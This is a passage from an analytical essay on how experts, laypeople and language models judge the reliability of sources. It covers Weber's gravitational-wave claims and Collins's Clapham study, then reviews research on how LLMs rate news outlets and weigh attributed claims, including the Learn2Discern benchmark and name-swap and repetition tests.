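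Someone who applied Goldman's test of which expert answers the other's points would have preferred Weber, because he had dealt with an objection and his critics had published no reply. They thought that replying would be a waste of time. At least one good reply did exist, in a letter from James Levine, one of the critics. Weber had argued that his way of processing the data was more sensitive because one strong pulse could cross the threshold several times and so produce several coincidences. Levine pointed out that noise would multiply in the same way, so the signal would stand out no better than before. Franklin takes this from Collins, who cites the letter in his history of the field.

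Collins (1999), in *Tantalus and the Aliens*, explains that the arguments with Weber had moved to conferences and less formal settings, as usually happens when a controversy matures. But between about 1985 and 1995, prominent scientists attacked his papers in leading journals, partly because they worried about funding for LIGO, a much larger detector then in preparation, and about members of Congress getting the wrong impression. They ignored the papers he published before and after that. Whether a paper got a printed reply therefore depended partly on whether it threatened LIGO's funding, and a reader who trusted a paper because nobody had criticized it in print would have been misled.

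A refereed journal's acceptance of Weber's work did not mean that the referees believed him. In the 1980s Weber claimed that a crystal small enough to hold in the hand could detect neutrinos, which are so elusive that other physicists used a 100,000-gallon tank. The result seemed impossible to one referee of his 1988 paper, but he recommended publication because Weber had presented data, calibrated his apparatus and described it. The referee later told Collins this, but readers of the journal saw only that it had published the paper.

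This is strong evidence that the literature can mislead, but Franklin's history also shows that much of the case against Weber was in print. Critics had reported a programming error that created false coincidences, and had noticed that Weber once found coincidences between recordings made four hours apart. A 1978 review article called his interpretation erroneous. By 1996, when Weber published a paper that specialists ignored, three groups had tested his neutrino claim and found nothing. A reader would have had to search beyond the 1996 paper to learn of this poor track record, and even a wide search would have turned up no verdict on the paper itself.

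Scientists can keep their credibility among specialists even when their results contradict theory. Vogt (2015), reviewing Collins's book *Are We All Scientific Experts Now?*, contrasts Weber with Raymond Davis, who measured far fewer neutrinos from the Sun than theory predicted. Other scientists challenged Davis for decades, but he kept his credibility among them and won a Nobel Prize in 2002.

### Ten physicists and a fringe paper

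Weber was famous, so people had written a lot about him. Collins found a better test in 2010, when a physicist he calls John Clapham sent him a paper. Clapham worked at an established university and had published the paper in a physics journal. He argued that LIGO could never detect a gravitational wave, because LIGO's light travels through a vacuum and the effect would appear only in certain materials. If he was right, a billion-dollar international effort had been pointless. One physicist in the field thought the paper looked professional, with clear figures and mostly well-explained equations.

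In *Rejecting Knowledge Claims*, Collins describes emailing a paper by Clapham to a dozen gravitational-wave physicists and asking what they would do with it. Of the ten who replied, none had heard of the paper or intended to study it further, and only one was sure he had heard of Clapham. Four complained that it cited Clapham's own work and a few little-known journals too much. Several recognised it as another attack on relativity, a kind of paper that most physicists had stopped reading decades earlier. The physicists turned out to be right about LIGO, which detected a gravitational wave in 2015 with its light still travelling through a vacuum.

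For these physicists, never having heard of a paper was a fairly good reason to ignore it. Suppose, for illustration, that a specialist has a 90% chance of hearing about a sound argument that LIGO cannot work, and a 10% chance of hearing about an unsound one. Not having heard of the argument then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, which lowers the probability that it is sound from 50% to 10%. A layperson would not have heard of it either way, so their ratio is 1. This is Levy's conditional again, applied by someone the news would have reached.

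Collins couldn't use that reason either. He had known these physicists for almost forty years, but he didn't know which journals and authors a physicist ought to have heard of. He could see that Clapham often cited himself, but one of the physicists pointed out that Collins cited himself about as often in the article reporting the study. An experienced physicist from another field searched for Clapham on the web and saw no obvious warning signs.

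The ten replies are weaker evidence than ten independent opinions would be. Collins did not bother to draw a careful sample, because he thinks any member of such a close community can describe its shared view. If he is right, the later replies add little to the first. A few of the physicists had grounds of their own. One had calculated years earlier how LIGO's kind of detector responds to gravitational waves, and another had continued to consider attacks on relativity until the mid-1990s.

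### Reading papers and belonging to a field

Collins uses the term "primary source knowledge" for what people can learn from technical papers alone. He distinguishes it from interactional expertise, which is the ability to talk about a field as its members do. People acquire this ability through years of conversation with specialists, even if they never do the research themselves. He thinks the gap between the two is wide, because papers seldom show how seriously specialists take a disagreement.

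Collins's most serious example is a 1999 speech by Thabo Mbeki, then president of South Africa. Doctors in other countries were widely using antiretroviral drugs to stop pregnant women from passing HIV to their babies. Mbeki declined to provide them, told parliament that the antiretroviral AZT was dangerous according to a large scientific literature, and urged members to read that literature on the internet. According to Collins, mainstream scientists had virtually no disagreement about short-term use in pregnancy and had argued only about long-term treatment. But a small group of outsiders still published objections, and to someone reading on the web, their papers looked like one side of a live dispute. Anyone could still find out that other countries were using the drugs, which was a useful clue.

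Collins describes most of what the physicists knew about Clapham as tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that people have not put into words. Some of it was skill, such as sensing from an abstract's style that the writer was protesting too much, but some was ordinary fact. For example, two of the physicists knew that Clapham's journal published papers that could not get through normal review. Once someone writes such a fact down, others can check it, and it can serve as a justified reason. A skill is harder to pass on, though others can still check how often the person who has it is right.

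Sometimes a fact is public but only experts know what it means. Physicists post most of their new work on a server called arXiv. *Automating the Horae* (2016) reports that arXiv rejected just under 1% of physics submissions outright in the year to June 2015. Moderators can also move a paper to the category "general physics", and all of Clapham's latest 40 papers were there. Physicists know that this category counts for less than the others, but an outsider would take the label to describe a broad subject. Now that Collins has explained this in print, a language model could learn it too.

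### What language models can learn from print

Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, extend the argument to language models. They say that new science starts in conversation within small groups of experts, who discard most ideas before anyone writes much about them. Models learn from text, so they should do well on settled science and badly where specialists are still deciding what to take seriously. Collins and Thorne allow that a model might happen to arrive at criteria like the physicists' from written sources alone, for example because few texts support Clapham's view of vacuums, but they object that a model relying on such statistics would also dismiss every radical new idea. That danger is real, but specialists also face it when they ignore papers they have never heard of. One of the ten physicists said he knew he might be missing an unknown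 Einstein.

Collins and Thorne did not show Clapham's paper to any model. Their closest test was to ask 18 models whether vaccines cause autism, and all of them said no. So the models could separate accepted from rejected science in this case. But scientists have rejected that claim openly in print, so the result can't show how models treat work that scientists reject by ignoring it. A better test would give models Clapham's paper and equally polished mainstream papers, both with and without web search. It would also include some papers that no sociologist has written about.

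Their other test, from April 2025, uses the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three boxes. One holds a car and the other two hold goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat and offers a switch. Switching raises the chance of winning the car from 1/3 to 2/3. Collins and Thorne added that the players had survived an apocalypse. All 20 models still advised switching. Collins and Thorne discarded the answers of four of the 14 people who replied, mainly for giving no explanation or for disputing the original solution. The other ten people all mentioned that a survivor might prefer the goat.

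The models probably had the knowledge they needed to solve the puzzle and did not apply it. Many people have written that food matters more than cars when civilisation collapses, and the models had almost certainly trained on some of that writing. Collins and Thorne conclude instead that the models failed because nobody had yet written about this version of the puzzle, though they come close to the first explanation when they say that a familiar puzzle can "overshadow" the details of a new one. If the first explanation is right, the experiment provides little evidence about knowledge that circulates only in speech. Newer models may do better, and Collins and Thorne expect them to once people have discussed the puzzle online.

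### Decisions on file and reasons in people's heads

The same problem arises in ordinary workplaces. Suppose Reid and Novak once worked for the same engineering firm. On four jobs, Novak warned that Reid had underestimated how deep the builders would have to dig to reach firm ground. The firm went ahead with Reid's plan each time, and on three of the jobs the builders had to dig deeper at extra cost. The files contain Reid's plans, the approvals and the invoices, but not Novak's warnings, because he gave them in meetings. Everyone who worked there at the time knows that Novak was usually right.

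Reid's name is on four approved plans in those files because he won the arguments, and the files don't include Novak's track record. An assistant that searches them may conclude that the firm had good reason to trust Reid.

Law firms have tried for decades to preserve this kind of context. A contract on file shows what the parties agreed, but not why a clause took an odd form or what the client gave up to get it. Outside the United States, many firms employ practice support lawyers, experienced lawyers who don't bill clients and add notes explaining when a document is worth reusing. Few large American firms hired many of them, and most relied on better search software instead. Some systems also file every email, draft and time entry under the client's case number, so someone could later reconstruct what happened. But lawyers label things inconsistently, firms delete old emails on a schedule,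 and nobody records most phone calls. By 2018 Ron Friedmann, a consultant to law firms, thought the field had largely given up on putting context into documents and was trying to help lawyers find the colleague who remembered it.

People also leave things out of the files on purpose. An opinion piece, ITPro's *Maintaining institutional memory is hard enough*, mentions disabled employees who arrange what they need informally with a boss, because disability meets with suspicion in formal systems. Most people are at least as careful about writing down that a colleague has poor judgement.

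### Missing, unsupplied and unused reasons

One reply is that people now type much of what they used to say. Collins and Thorne themselves treat emails and text messages between people who know each other as a continuation of conversation, and Collins collected the ten physicists' opinions by email. Many offices also keep chat messages, meeting transcripts and reviewers' comments on drafts. If Novak had typed his warnings into the firm's chat, an assistant that could read the chat and the invoices could work out his track record, perhaps more accurately than his colleagues, who probably remember the most expensive jobs best. The assistant would then be at a disadvantage only if it lacked access to those records.

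Collins and Thorne accept that models may soon be able to learn from speech. They think this would be dangerous, because scientists control who takes part in their conversations, whereas developers could not control or correct so much speech. They also doubt that listening would be enough. Collins spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists and still lacks the general physics training they all started with. This is a good argument against letting a model do the physicists' job of sorting papers, but choosing between experts takes less expertise. If specialists explain in a transcript that Clapham's journal takes papers that others reject, a reader can use that fact even if they couldn't recognise a fringe paper unaided.

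Records of conversations can be wrong or incomplete. The ITPro writer complains that transcription software adds things nobody said, and an invented remark about Novak would look like a real one. People who know that an assistant reads the chat may also share their frankest judgements elsewhere. Even with good records, a model may not use them well. Collins and Thorne hope to study what speech would add, but the models in their tests received only a short written question.

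If an assistant recommends Reid despite Novak's better record at the firm, there are three possible explanations. Perhaps nobody wrote down Novak's warnings, or the email containing them was deleted, so no search could find them and the owner would have to ask someone who was there. Perhaps the warnings are in a private chat or email that the assistant could not read. Or perhaps the assistant had the warnings in its input and they made no difference, as has happened with other facts about sources in controlled experiments.

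The three can produce identical answers, but the owner can try to tell them apart. Suppose a former colleague says that Novak's warnings proved right on three jobs out of four. The owner can add this to the question and ask again. If the assistant now favours Novak, it probably lacked the fact before. The colleague may know whether there is a written record it could have read. If it still favours Reid, it isn't necessarily wrong, because four jobs are few and concerned the depth of firm ground, not the cause of cracks. The owner could then ask about an imaginary Novak who had correctly diagnosed the cracks in nineteen of twenty houses where Reid had got them wrong. If even that makes no difference, giving the assistant more of the firm's files is unlikely to help.

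## News outlets: rating their reliability and acting on the rating

An assistant may know a fact about a source and still give the same answer it would have given without it. News outlets are convenient for studying this because professional raters have published ratings of thousands of them. Researchers can test whether a model can say which source is more reliable (identification) by asking it how reliable an outlet is and comparing its answer with the raters'. They can also test whether an outlet's reliability changes the model's answer (influence) by telling the model what the outlet reported and measuring how far its answer moves.

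### How six models rated news sites

NewsGuard, a company that also audits chatbots, employs journalists to rate news sites. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) explains that they score each site from 0 to 100, using criteria such as whether it corrects its errors and discloses its owners. A second service, Media Bias/Fact Check, sorts sites into low, medium and high credibility.

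In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave six models the homepage text of English-language sites that NewsGuard rates as reliable or unreliable. The models were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Mistral Large 2, Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model had to call the site reliable or unreliable, place it on a scale from left to right and list keywords to explain its rating. The researchers did not define reliability or show the models NewsGuard's criteria. All six models returned usable answers for 2,286 of the 2,302 homepages that had enough text.

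Depending on the model, 85% to 97% of ratings for unreliable sites agreed with NewsGuard's. The models did worse on reliable sites. GPT-4o mini called 32% of them unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. Loru and colleagues suggest that a homepage may not show everything NewsGuard considers, such as a site's policy on corrections.

Because of these errors, a verdict of "reliable" from Llama 4 Maverick is stronger evidence than a verdict of "unreliable". Even if the model caught 97% of the unreliable sites, the likelihood ratio for "unreliable" would be 0.97/0.35, or 2.8, which would raise the probability that a site is unreliable from 50% to 73%. If it caught only 85%, the ratio for "reliable" would still be 0.65/0.15, or 4.3, which would raise the probability that a site is reliable from 50% to 81%. But neither verdict adds much for someone who already has NewsGuard's rating, because the model's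 training text may have included that rating or articles that repeated it.

The comparison with Media Bias/Fact Check covered 916 sites. The models often matched more than 90% of its low and high ratings. They differed on sites of medium credibility. Llama 4 Maverick rated 77% of these unreliable, while Gemini 1.5 Flash split them more evenly. The models had to choose between "reliable" and "unreliable", and neither label is right for these sites, so the disagreement mostly reflects different thresholds.

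Among sites that NewsGuard rates as reliable, the models also misclassified right-leaning ones as unreliable more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues doubt that this reflects a partisan preference. They think it more likely that extremist language and misinformation often occur together in the training text, so the models confuse legitimate right-leaning journalism with conspiracy sites that use some of the same words.

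They did not test this explanation, but a rater who used political leaning to judge reliability would make the same kind of error even if leaning predicted reliability on average. Suppose 70% of right-leaning sites were unreliable. A rater who called all of them unreliable would be right 70% of the time but wrong about every reliable one. A site's politics would be a poor basis for its rating when the rater could read its corrections instead.

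### What the keywords show

Each model gave three lists of keywords: words that justified its rating, words from the homepage that had supposedly decided it, and words that summarised the page. The justifications for reliable sites included transparency, neutrality and factual reporting, while those for unreliable sites included conspiracy, bias and misinformation. The supposedly decisive words for unreliable sites often included "trump", "biden" and "deep state". The summaries of reliable and unreliable sites overlapped a good deal. Loru and colleagues conclude that the sites often cover similar topics and differ more in how they present them.

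The keyword lists are weak evidence of how the models arrived at their ratings, though a human rater might well use the same words. An earlier version of the study, *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), prints the prompt, in which the researchers asked for the rating first and the keywords afterwards. If the models kept to that order, the keywords, like the remark about Novak's insurer, came too late to have caused the ratings. The researchers could have tested whether the word "Trump" on a homepage influenced its rating by substituting a less divisive politician's name. They didn't, and they describe the keywords as indirect evidence.

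They also report that right-leaning keywords appear mostly in descriptions of unreliable sites. But they calculated a keyword's leaning by averaging the leanings that the models had assigned to the sites it described. If a model rates many right-leaning sites as unreliable, the words it uses for unreliable sites will come out as right-leaning, whatever the words mean. The keywords therefore add little to the evidence from the error rates.

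In a more informative test, the researchers gave the models only a site's web address and measured the ratings by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed sites and false alarms. Gemini scored 0.78, compared with 0.86 when it had the homepage, and GPT scored 0.77, compared with 0.79. So GPT did almost as well without reading anything on the site. In the main test, the prompt told the models to judge only by the page's contents, but a homepage usually displays the outlet's name, so they may have relied on the outlet's reputation there too.

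### Whether the models only simulate judgement

Loru and colleagues argue that this agreement with experts hides a difference in how the models reach their ratings. The models produced sensible ratings without being given the experts' criteria, produced nearly the same ratings when given only an outlet's web address, and explained their ratings in stock terms. The researchers infer that the models may rely on associations between words and what they learned about outlets in training, whereas an expert would apply standards to evidence. They call the result "epistemia", an illusion of knowledge that arises when plausible language replaces verification.

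Researchers tried to compare how people and a model rate news outlets by giving both the same procedure. Fifty native Italian speakers with no training in assessing credibility each picked five of six criteria, ranked them and applied them to six Italian news sites, reading up to two articles per site. Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same steps, and 27 sites had ratings from both.

People and the model nearly always ranked factual accuracy first. The model usually ranked transparency about ownership in its top three, while people often ranked it last and cared more about manipulative language and professional writing. The people's ratings had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's. The model identified every unreliable site, but also rejected 77% of the sites that people considered reliable.

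These results don't fit the argument well. Professional fact-checkers look for transparency about ownership, and it was the people who went by style. *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models*, a summary from the researchers' own university, Sapienza University of Rome, likewise says that people use rhetorical, stylistic and emotional criteria. Loru and colleagues think that when people put factual accuracy first, it probably reflects deliberation, but they attribute the same choice by the model to associations between words. The experiment collected a ranking from both, so the ranking can't justify the different interpretations. It also doesn't show whether the model applied its criteria once it had read the site.

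Walter Quattrociocchi, one of the researchers, makes a much stronger claim in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*. He writes that a model "cannot represent truth in the first place" and cannot distinguish reliable claims from unreliable ones except by analogy to earlier language. He adds that the models' justifications reflected patterns in language, whereas people referred to facts, past events and experience. But according to the journal paper, the fifty people gave scores and a yes or no for each site, without any written justification to compare.

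*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) develops the same idea of epistemia into a general theory. It describes language models as systems that complete patterns by moving through a graph of linguistic transitions, without forming beliefs or models of the world. This argument rests on how models work, so it would be equally strong or weak if the fifty Italians had ranked the criteria exactly as Gemini did. The ratings of news sites can therefore give it little support.

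Some evidence from inside a model suggests that more than vocabulary is involved. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) studied how models that read pictures of news articles respond to the outlet's name at the top, and in one model they found an internal signal for an outlet's credibility. The model's ranking of eight outlets was similar to Media Bias/Fact Check's, with a rank correlation of 0.88, although with so few outlets the true figure could plausibly be as low as 0.26. When Liao and Cao adjusted the signal, the outlet's name overrode the article's content 41% less. This supports the suspicion that models rely on reputation, and shows that reputation affects the verdict and isn't just a phrase added afterwards.

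A rating based on reputation is useful if the reputation is deserved, and a journalist could also rate most of these sites from memory. But reputation doesn't help with an unknown outlet, or with a respected one that has recently dismissed its fact-checkers. Researchers could test whether a model uses other evidence by inventing a news site, giving it a page of promptly corrected errors in one version and a record of ignored complaints in another, and comparing the model's ratings. If the ratings differed, the model would be responding to evidence about reliability, whether or not we call that judgement.

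### One trial of Learn2Discern

GPT-4o mini can tell most unreliable outlets from reliable ones. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested whether an outlet's reliability affects how far a model accepts its claims. They built a benchmark called Learn2Discern and ran nearly 670,000 trials on 13 models, including GPT-4o mini.

The study used 132 news outlets, 22 for each combination of three levels of popularity and two levels of reliability. An outlet's reliability score combines ratings from several organisations, which mostly agree. The 4,248 questions all have numerical answers. Some are trivia or common knowledge, some are real search engine queries, and others ask for figures from the World Bank or from surveys of American opinion.

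Suppose the question is how many counties New York State has. The true answer, T, is 62. The model first answers 60, which is its prior, P₁. The researchers multiply the true answer by a third, a half, one, two or three to get a claim, C. Here they double it to 124. They tell the model that a particular outlet said the answer is 124, then ask the question again. The model now answers 80, which is its posterior, P₂.

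The size of the update is Δ = |P₁ − P₂|, or 20 in this case. Source discernment is

ρ(Δ, R)

where R is the outlet's reliability score and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. It is positive if larger updates tend to go with more reliable outlets, and 0 if there is no tendency either way.

To define truth discernment, Ashkinaze and colleagues first calculate how much closer the claim is to the truth than the model's prior was:

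I = |P₁ − T| − |C − T|

The model's answer was off by 2 counties and the claim is off by 62, so I = 2 − 62 = −60, and adopting the claim would make the answer much worse. Truth discernment is ρ(Δ, I), which is positive if the model moves further for claims that would improve its answer.

Reliability propensity compares pairs of trials that have the same question and multiplier but different outlets. It is the probability that the model moves further for the more reliable outlet, with a tie counting as half. A model that ignored the outlets would score 0.5.

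### How little the outlet mattered

The outlet's reliability made almost no difference to any of the 13 models. Five of them illustrate the range.

| Model | Source discernment | Reliability propensity | Truth discernment | Correct answers kept against a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.025 | 0.51 | −0.25 | 53% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.030 | 0.51 | 0.001 | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 87% |
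| GPT-5 mini | 0.032 | 0.51 | 0.13 | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 0.032 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 92% |

Ties may hide a somewhat larger effect. The models left their answers unchanged in 48% of all trials, and two unchanged answers make a tie, which counts as 0.5. If a model tied in 80% of pairs and moved further for the better outlet in 60% of the rest, its propensity would be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.52. The same score could also come from a very slight tendency across all pairs.

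If GPT-4o mini's explanation for accepting a figure were that the outlet was reliable, that might be a sound reason. But these results give grounds to doubt that it would be the actual reason, because the model's answers moved about as far when the outlet was unreliable.

The models relied about twice as much on popularity as on reliability, with correlations of 0.07 and 0.03. Despite this ratio, the effect was small, as popularity accounted for only about half of one per cent of the variation in how the updates ranked (0.07² ≈ 0.005). Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that models learn to use popularity as a shortcut to trustworthiness.

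Newer and larger models generally had better truth discernment and kept more of their correct answers, but their source discernment did not improve consistently. It rose slightly, from 0.03 in GPT-4o mini to 0.06 in GPT-4o, then fell to 0.032 in GPT-5. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that better reasoning helps a model detect an implausible number, whereas judging an outlet requires specific knowledge that training may not supply. But Loru and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini had a good deal of that knowledge, so a lack of it can't be the whole explanation.

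The newest model tested, GPT-5, is more than a year old. Its successors may do better, but the change in performance from GPT-4o to GPT-5 gives no reason to expect that they will.

"This outlet said the answer is 124" sounds like hearsay, which a sensible reasoner might discount whatever the outlet, so the researchers also gave GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini the same claims in two other ways. One prompt stated that the model had searched the web and verified what the outlet said, and the other presented the claim as a search result. Source discernment stayed close to zero with both prompts.

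This answers the worry about hearsay, but not a related one about the choice of authority. One type of question asks for a country's pupil-teacher ratio decades ago. A good newspaper has no special knowledge of that figure and would have to copy it from the World Bank. Ratings of news outlets mostly concern how they handle news, so they may be a poor guide to which outlet copies a statistic correctly. A careful person would probably still trust the better newspaper, but only somewhat more.

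Trusting the better outlets wouldn't have made the models more accurate in this experiment either, because the researchers assigned true and false figures to outlets regardless of their reliability. This was a sensible way to separate the effect of the outlet from that of the number, and each trial was a fresh conversation, so the models couldn't have discovered that reliability didn't predict accuracy. But the experiment can't show how much accuracy a model would lose in a real search by distinguishing poorly between reliable and unreliable outlets.

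### Asking models to respond to the truth

Truth discernment is harder to interpret, because a model that treated every claim alike would not necessarily score 0. Suppose a model correctly answers 62 and then moves halfway towards any claim it is given. For claims of 31, 124 and 186, it moves by 15.5, 31 and 62, while I is −31, −62 and −124. The worst claims produce the largest movements, so its truth discernment is −1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's −0.25 may therefore reflect a general readiness to accept claims, which would also explain why it kept only 53% of its correct answers. By the same reasoning, GPT-5's 0.22 is probably more impressive than it looks. Both scores are well outside the margin of error around 0, although Ashkinaze and colleagues describe the models collectively as near chance.

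The principle behind the measure is that a model should update more when a claim brings it closer to the truth. A model can't follow this as an instruction, because if it could already identify the truth, its first answer would have been right. But it may still be able to tell a plausible answer from an implausible one when it can't produce the right answer itself, just as someone who has forgotten how many counties New York has might find 62 plausible and 186 absurd. Truth discernment measures something like this ability.

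That would also explain why, across the study's 65 combinations of model and dataset, models were more likely to revise their answers in the right direction where their first answers had been more accurate (ρ = 0.58). The knowledge that produces a good first answer also helps a model recognise a bad correction, so searching the web may not make up for what a model doesn't know.

A third principle in the study requires a model to keep a correct answer whatever a source says. This can conflict with the principle about reliable sources. Suppose the correct answer is 62, a model is 70% sure of it, and a very reliable outlet reports 60. The model should give the outlet's figure some weight, but it breaks the third principle if it changes its answer at all. A well-calibrated model would sometimes give up a correct answer because a good source disagreed, as a reasonable person would.

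Ashkinaze and colleagues also asked 299 American chatbot users, matched to the US population in age and sex, to rate their agreement with the three principles from 1 to 9. For the principle about reliable sources, 96% of the 144 people in the second round answered above the midpoint. This is the main result for that principle because the first round had used a slightly inconsistent example. In the whole sample, 93% answered above the midpoint for moving towards the truth and 84% for keeping correct answers. Between 74% and 88% said they would trust a chatbot less if it broke a principle.

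The survey is good evidence that users want reliable sources to count for more, but weaker evidence for the other two principles, because its examples gave respondents the correct answer. In one, a chatbot initially estimates that Africa has 50 countries, when the true number is 54, and then finds one source that gives 53 and another that gives 40. Almost anyone who knows the true number would want the chatbot to move towards 53, but the chatbot doesn't have that number.

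### Rating the outlet before answering

Low source discernment could mean that the models misjudged the outlets' reliability, or that they judged it correctly but did not use that judgement in their answers. To find out which, Ashkinaze and colleagues tried a prompt that asked the model to rate the outlet's reliability from 0 to 1 before giving its new answer. Source discernment rose to 0.089, about three times the usual level but still low.

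The models' ratings correlated at 0.41 with the published scores, so they partly reflected which outlets were reliable. When the researchers replaced the published scores with the models' own ratings, source discernment was 0.46. The researchers conclude that the models misjudge outlets and also fail to apply their own judgements fully.

Besides asking for a rating, the prompt told the model to update significantly for highly reliable sources and minimally for less reliable ones, so that instruction may have produced some or all of the gain. Another prompt, which contained similar instructions and asked the model to weigh the evidence using Bayesian reasoning, also raised source discernment, but it made models abandon more correct answers.

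The 0.46 may also overstate how much the ratings influenced the answers, because the model saw the claim before it rated the outlet. If an outlet supposedly said that New York has 186 counties, the model might have found the number implausible and, for that reason, both given the outlet a low rating and rejected the number. The low rating and the small update would then be correlated even though the rating didn't cause the update. A rough calculation also suggests that the 0.46 is an overstatement. If the ratings depended only on the outlets, and the outlets affected the updates only through the ratings, source discernment should have been about 0.41 × 0.46, or 0.19, but it was less than half of that.

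Asking an assistant to rate its sources before it answers is still worth trying, since it takes only one sentence and seems to help a little. Researchers could test whether the ratings themselves contribute to any improvement by asking for them in separate conversations, before the assistant has seen a claim, and checking how well they predict which outlets it follows.

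## Identical text under different names

In Learn2Discern, a model could reject an implausible figure without considering which outlet had reported it. Changing only the name on a text tests more directly whether the name matters. Suppose the owner makes two copies of one engineering report, signs one "Reid" and the other "Novak", and asks an assistant which report is better. If the assistant chooses Reid's copy whichever comes first, the name must have determined its choice, even if it says that Reid's argument is more careful.

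### What the models chose

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, ran tests of this kind on twelve models. They gave each model pairs of news stories or research papers with the same content but different outlet or journal names, and asked it to pick the better one on criteria such as journalistic standards for news stories. The researchers controlled for the order of the items and recorded how often the models chose each name.

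The choices between journals were often sensible. The *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) won 96% of the time when the papers were about health, but only 19% when they were about computer vision. So the models took some account of a journal's speciality rather than simply favouring the most famous one. Viewers needed to consider the experts' specialities in the same way when Köhler, a lung specialist, argued with an epidemiologist about air pollution. But for papers on computational linguistics, the models oddly ranked *Symmetry*, a journal of physics and mathematics, above a specialist conference on machine translation.

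A score of 96% shows that a preference is consistent, but not that it is strong. If two papers are otherwise the same, someone who thinks NEJM is slightly more reliable should choose its paper every time, because nothing counts in favour of the other one. This may be why names mattered so much here and so little in Learn2Discern, where the outlet was weighed against the model's own estimate of the right figure. To measure how much a name counts, researchers have to set it against a difference in content.

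Liao and Cao made pictures of news articles, with two versions of each article that reported the same facts. One version attributed them to named people and public records, while the other used anonymous sources and sensational language. They put the name of a respected outlet or a tabloid at the top and asked a model whether this was a credible news source. The model favoured "yes" by about 5 to 1 when the badly sourced version carried a respected name, and "no" by almost 3 to 1 when the well-sourced version carried a tabloid's name. Overall, the name counted about 1.8 times as much as the sourcing. Across seven models, this ratio ranged from 0.44 to 3.44.

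The model could recognise poor sourcing, because when Liao and Cao asked whether the article cited specific sources, its answer depended on the text and hardly at all on the outlet. They conclude that the model defers to the outlet over the evidence. But their main question was "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?", and a reasonable person would probably still say yes after reading one badly sourced article in the *New York Times*. Asking whether the article's claims were true would have been a fairer test of deference.

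Khan and colleagues also used real news to separate the effect of an outlet's name from the effect of its content. AllSides, a website that compares media coverage, supplied articles from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet on each of 3,855 events. Models picked one article per event, with the outlets' names hidden, shown or swapped. Showing the names changed the models' choices substantially, and swapping them changed the choices again. Articles from right-leaning outlets were chosen more often under the names of left-leaning or centrist ones. So some of what looks like a preference for left-leaning content is a preference for particular outlets.

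Most of the models were small. The two from OpenAI were GPT-4.1 Mini and Nano, and many of the others had at most 8 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). The larger models in the study generally had stronger preferences, which gives some reason to expect the same of the biggest commercial models, but Khan and colleagues did not test those.

### Asking a model whom it trusts

The owner could ask the assistant whether it trusts Reid more than Novak. Khan and colleagues compared the rankings that models gave when asked directly with the rankings implied by their choices. Agreement varied widely between models and types of source. GPT-4.1 Mini, for instance, seemed to favour news sources with fewer followers when asked directly, but its choices favoured those with more.

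*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found the same problem in 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It compared the models' answers to direct questions with their actual choices in 195 combinations of a model and a pair of source types. Asking directly produced a stronger preference in the same direction in 139 combinations, and a significant preference in the opposite direction in 38, or about a fifth. A model's stated preferences are therefore some evidence about its choices, but a poor substitute for observing them.

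Small changes in how a source is described can also alter a model's choices. In Khan and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name, but only 53% under its handle on X. Models also treated an outlet described by its age differently from one described by its founding year, though both convey the same information. A preference based on a source's record should stay the same however the name is written. Khan and colleagues add that people could exploit this weakness by inventing deceptive names.

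### A weaker source that repeats itself

Schuster and colleagues avoided real reputations. They took fictional people, organisations and other entities from an existing dataset, NeoQA, and altered one fact about each, such as the location of a company's headquarters, to produce two conflicting tables. They attributed each table to an invented source. Suppose a model gives each location a probability of 50% when the tables have no sources. If it gives the first location 60% when the first table is attributed to a government agency and the second to a social media user, its preference for the agency is 10 percentage points.

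Overall, the models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers. An academic title made only a slight difference, which is a little surprising given how much people rely on titles.

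The preference for institutions was easy to reverse. When two social media users each had a separate table giving the same answer, every model favoured their answer over the government agency's, and the average preference moved by 34 points. Schuster and colleagues still found a 30-point shift when they printed one user's table twice, but only a 6-point shift when they put both users' names above a single table. The models therefore seem to have responded more to the repeated table than to the second witness, which could have been a reasonable basis for the shift.

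A justified weighting would do nearly the opposite. A second user might have independent knowledge, but a second copy of the first user's table adds no more evidence than Marsh's automatic signature did. The models responded mainly to how often the text appeared, which could cause serious harm on the web, where pages often copy one another.

The experiment measured the probabilities that models gave to each answer without writing out any reasoning. A model that reasoned first might notice that two tables were identical. Telling the models to assess the sources' credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences.

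Schuster and colleagues got better results by retraining a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to answer as it originally would have without the repetition, and by telling it to consider credibility. In a comparison between a government agency and a table with no source, this cut the effect of repetition from 46 points to 10, although the preference for the agency also fell, from 30 points to 22. The method makes a model's preferences more consistent but doesn't improve them, because it copies the preferences the model started with.

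### Agents that search for themselves

An assistant that searches the web rarely chooses between two items with the same content. In *Source Preference in the Wild* (October 2026), Song, Park and colleagues studied more realistic choices with 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each model acted as an agent, writing its own search queries, reading up to ten results and selecting from them. The requests were about products, hotels and scholarly papers.

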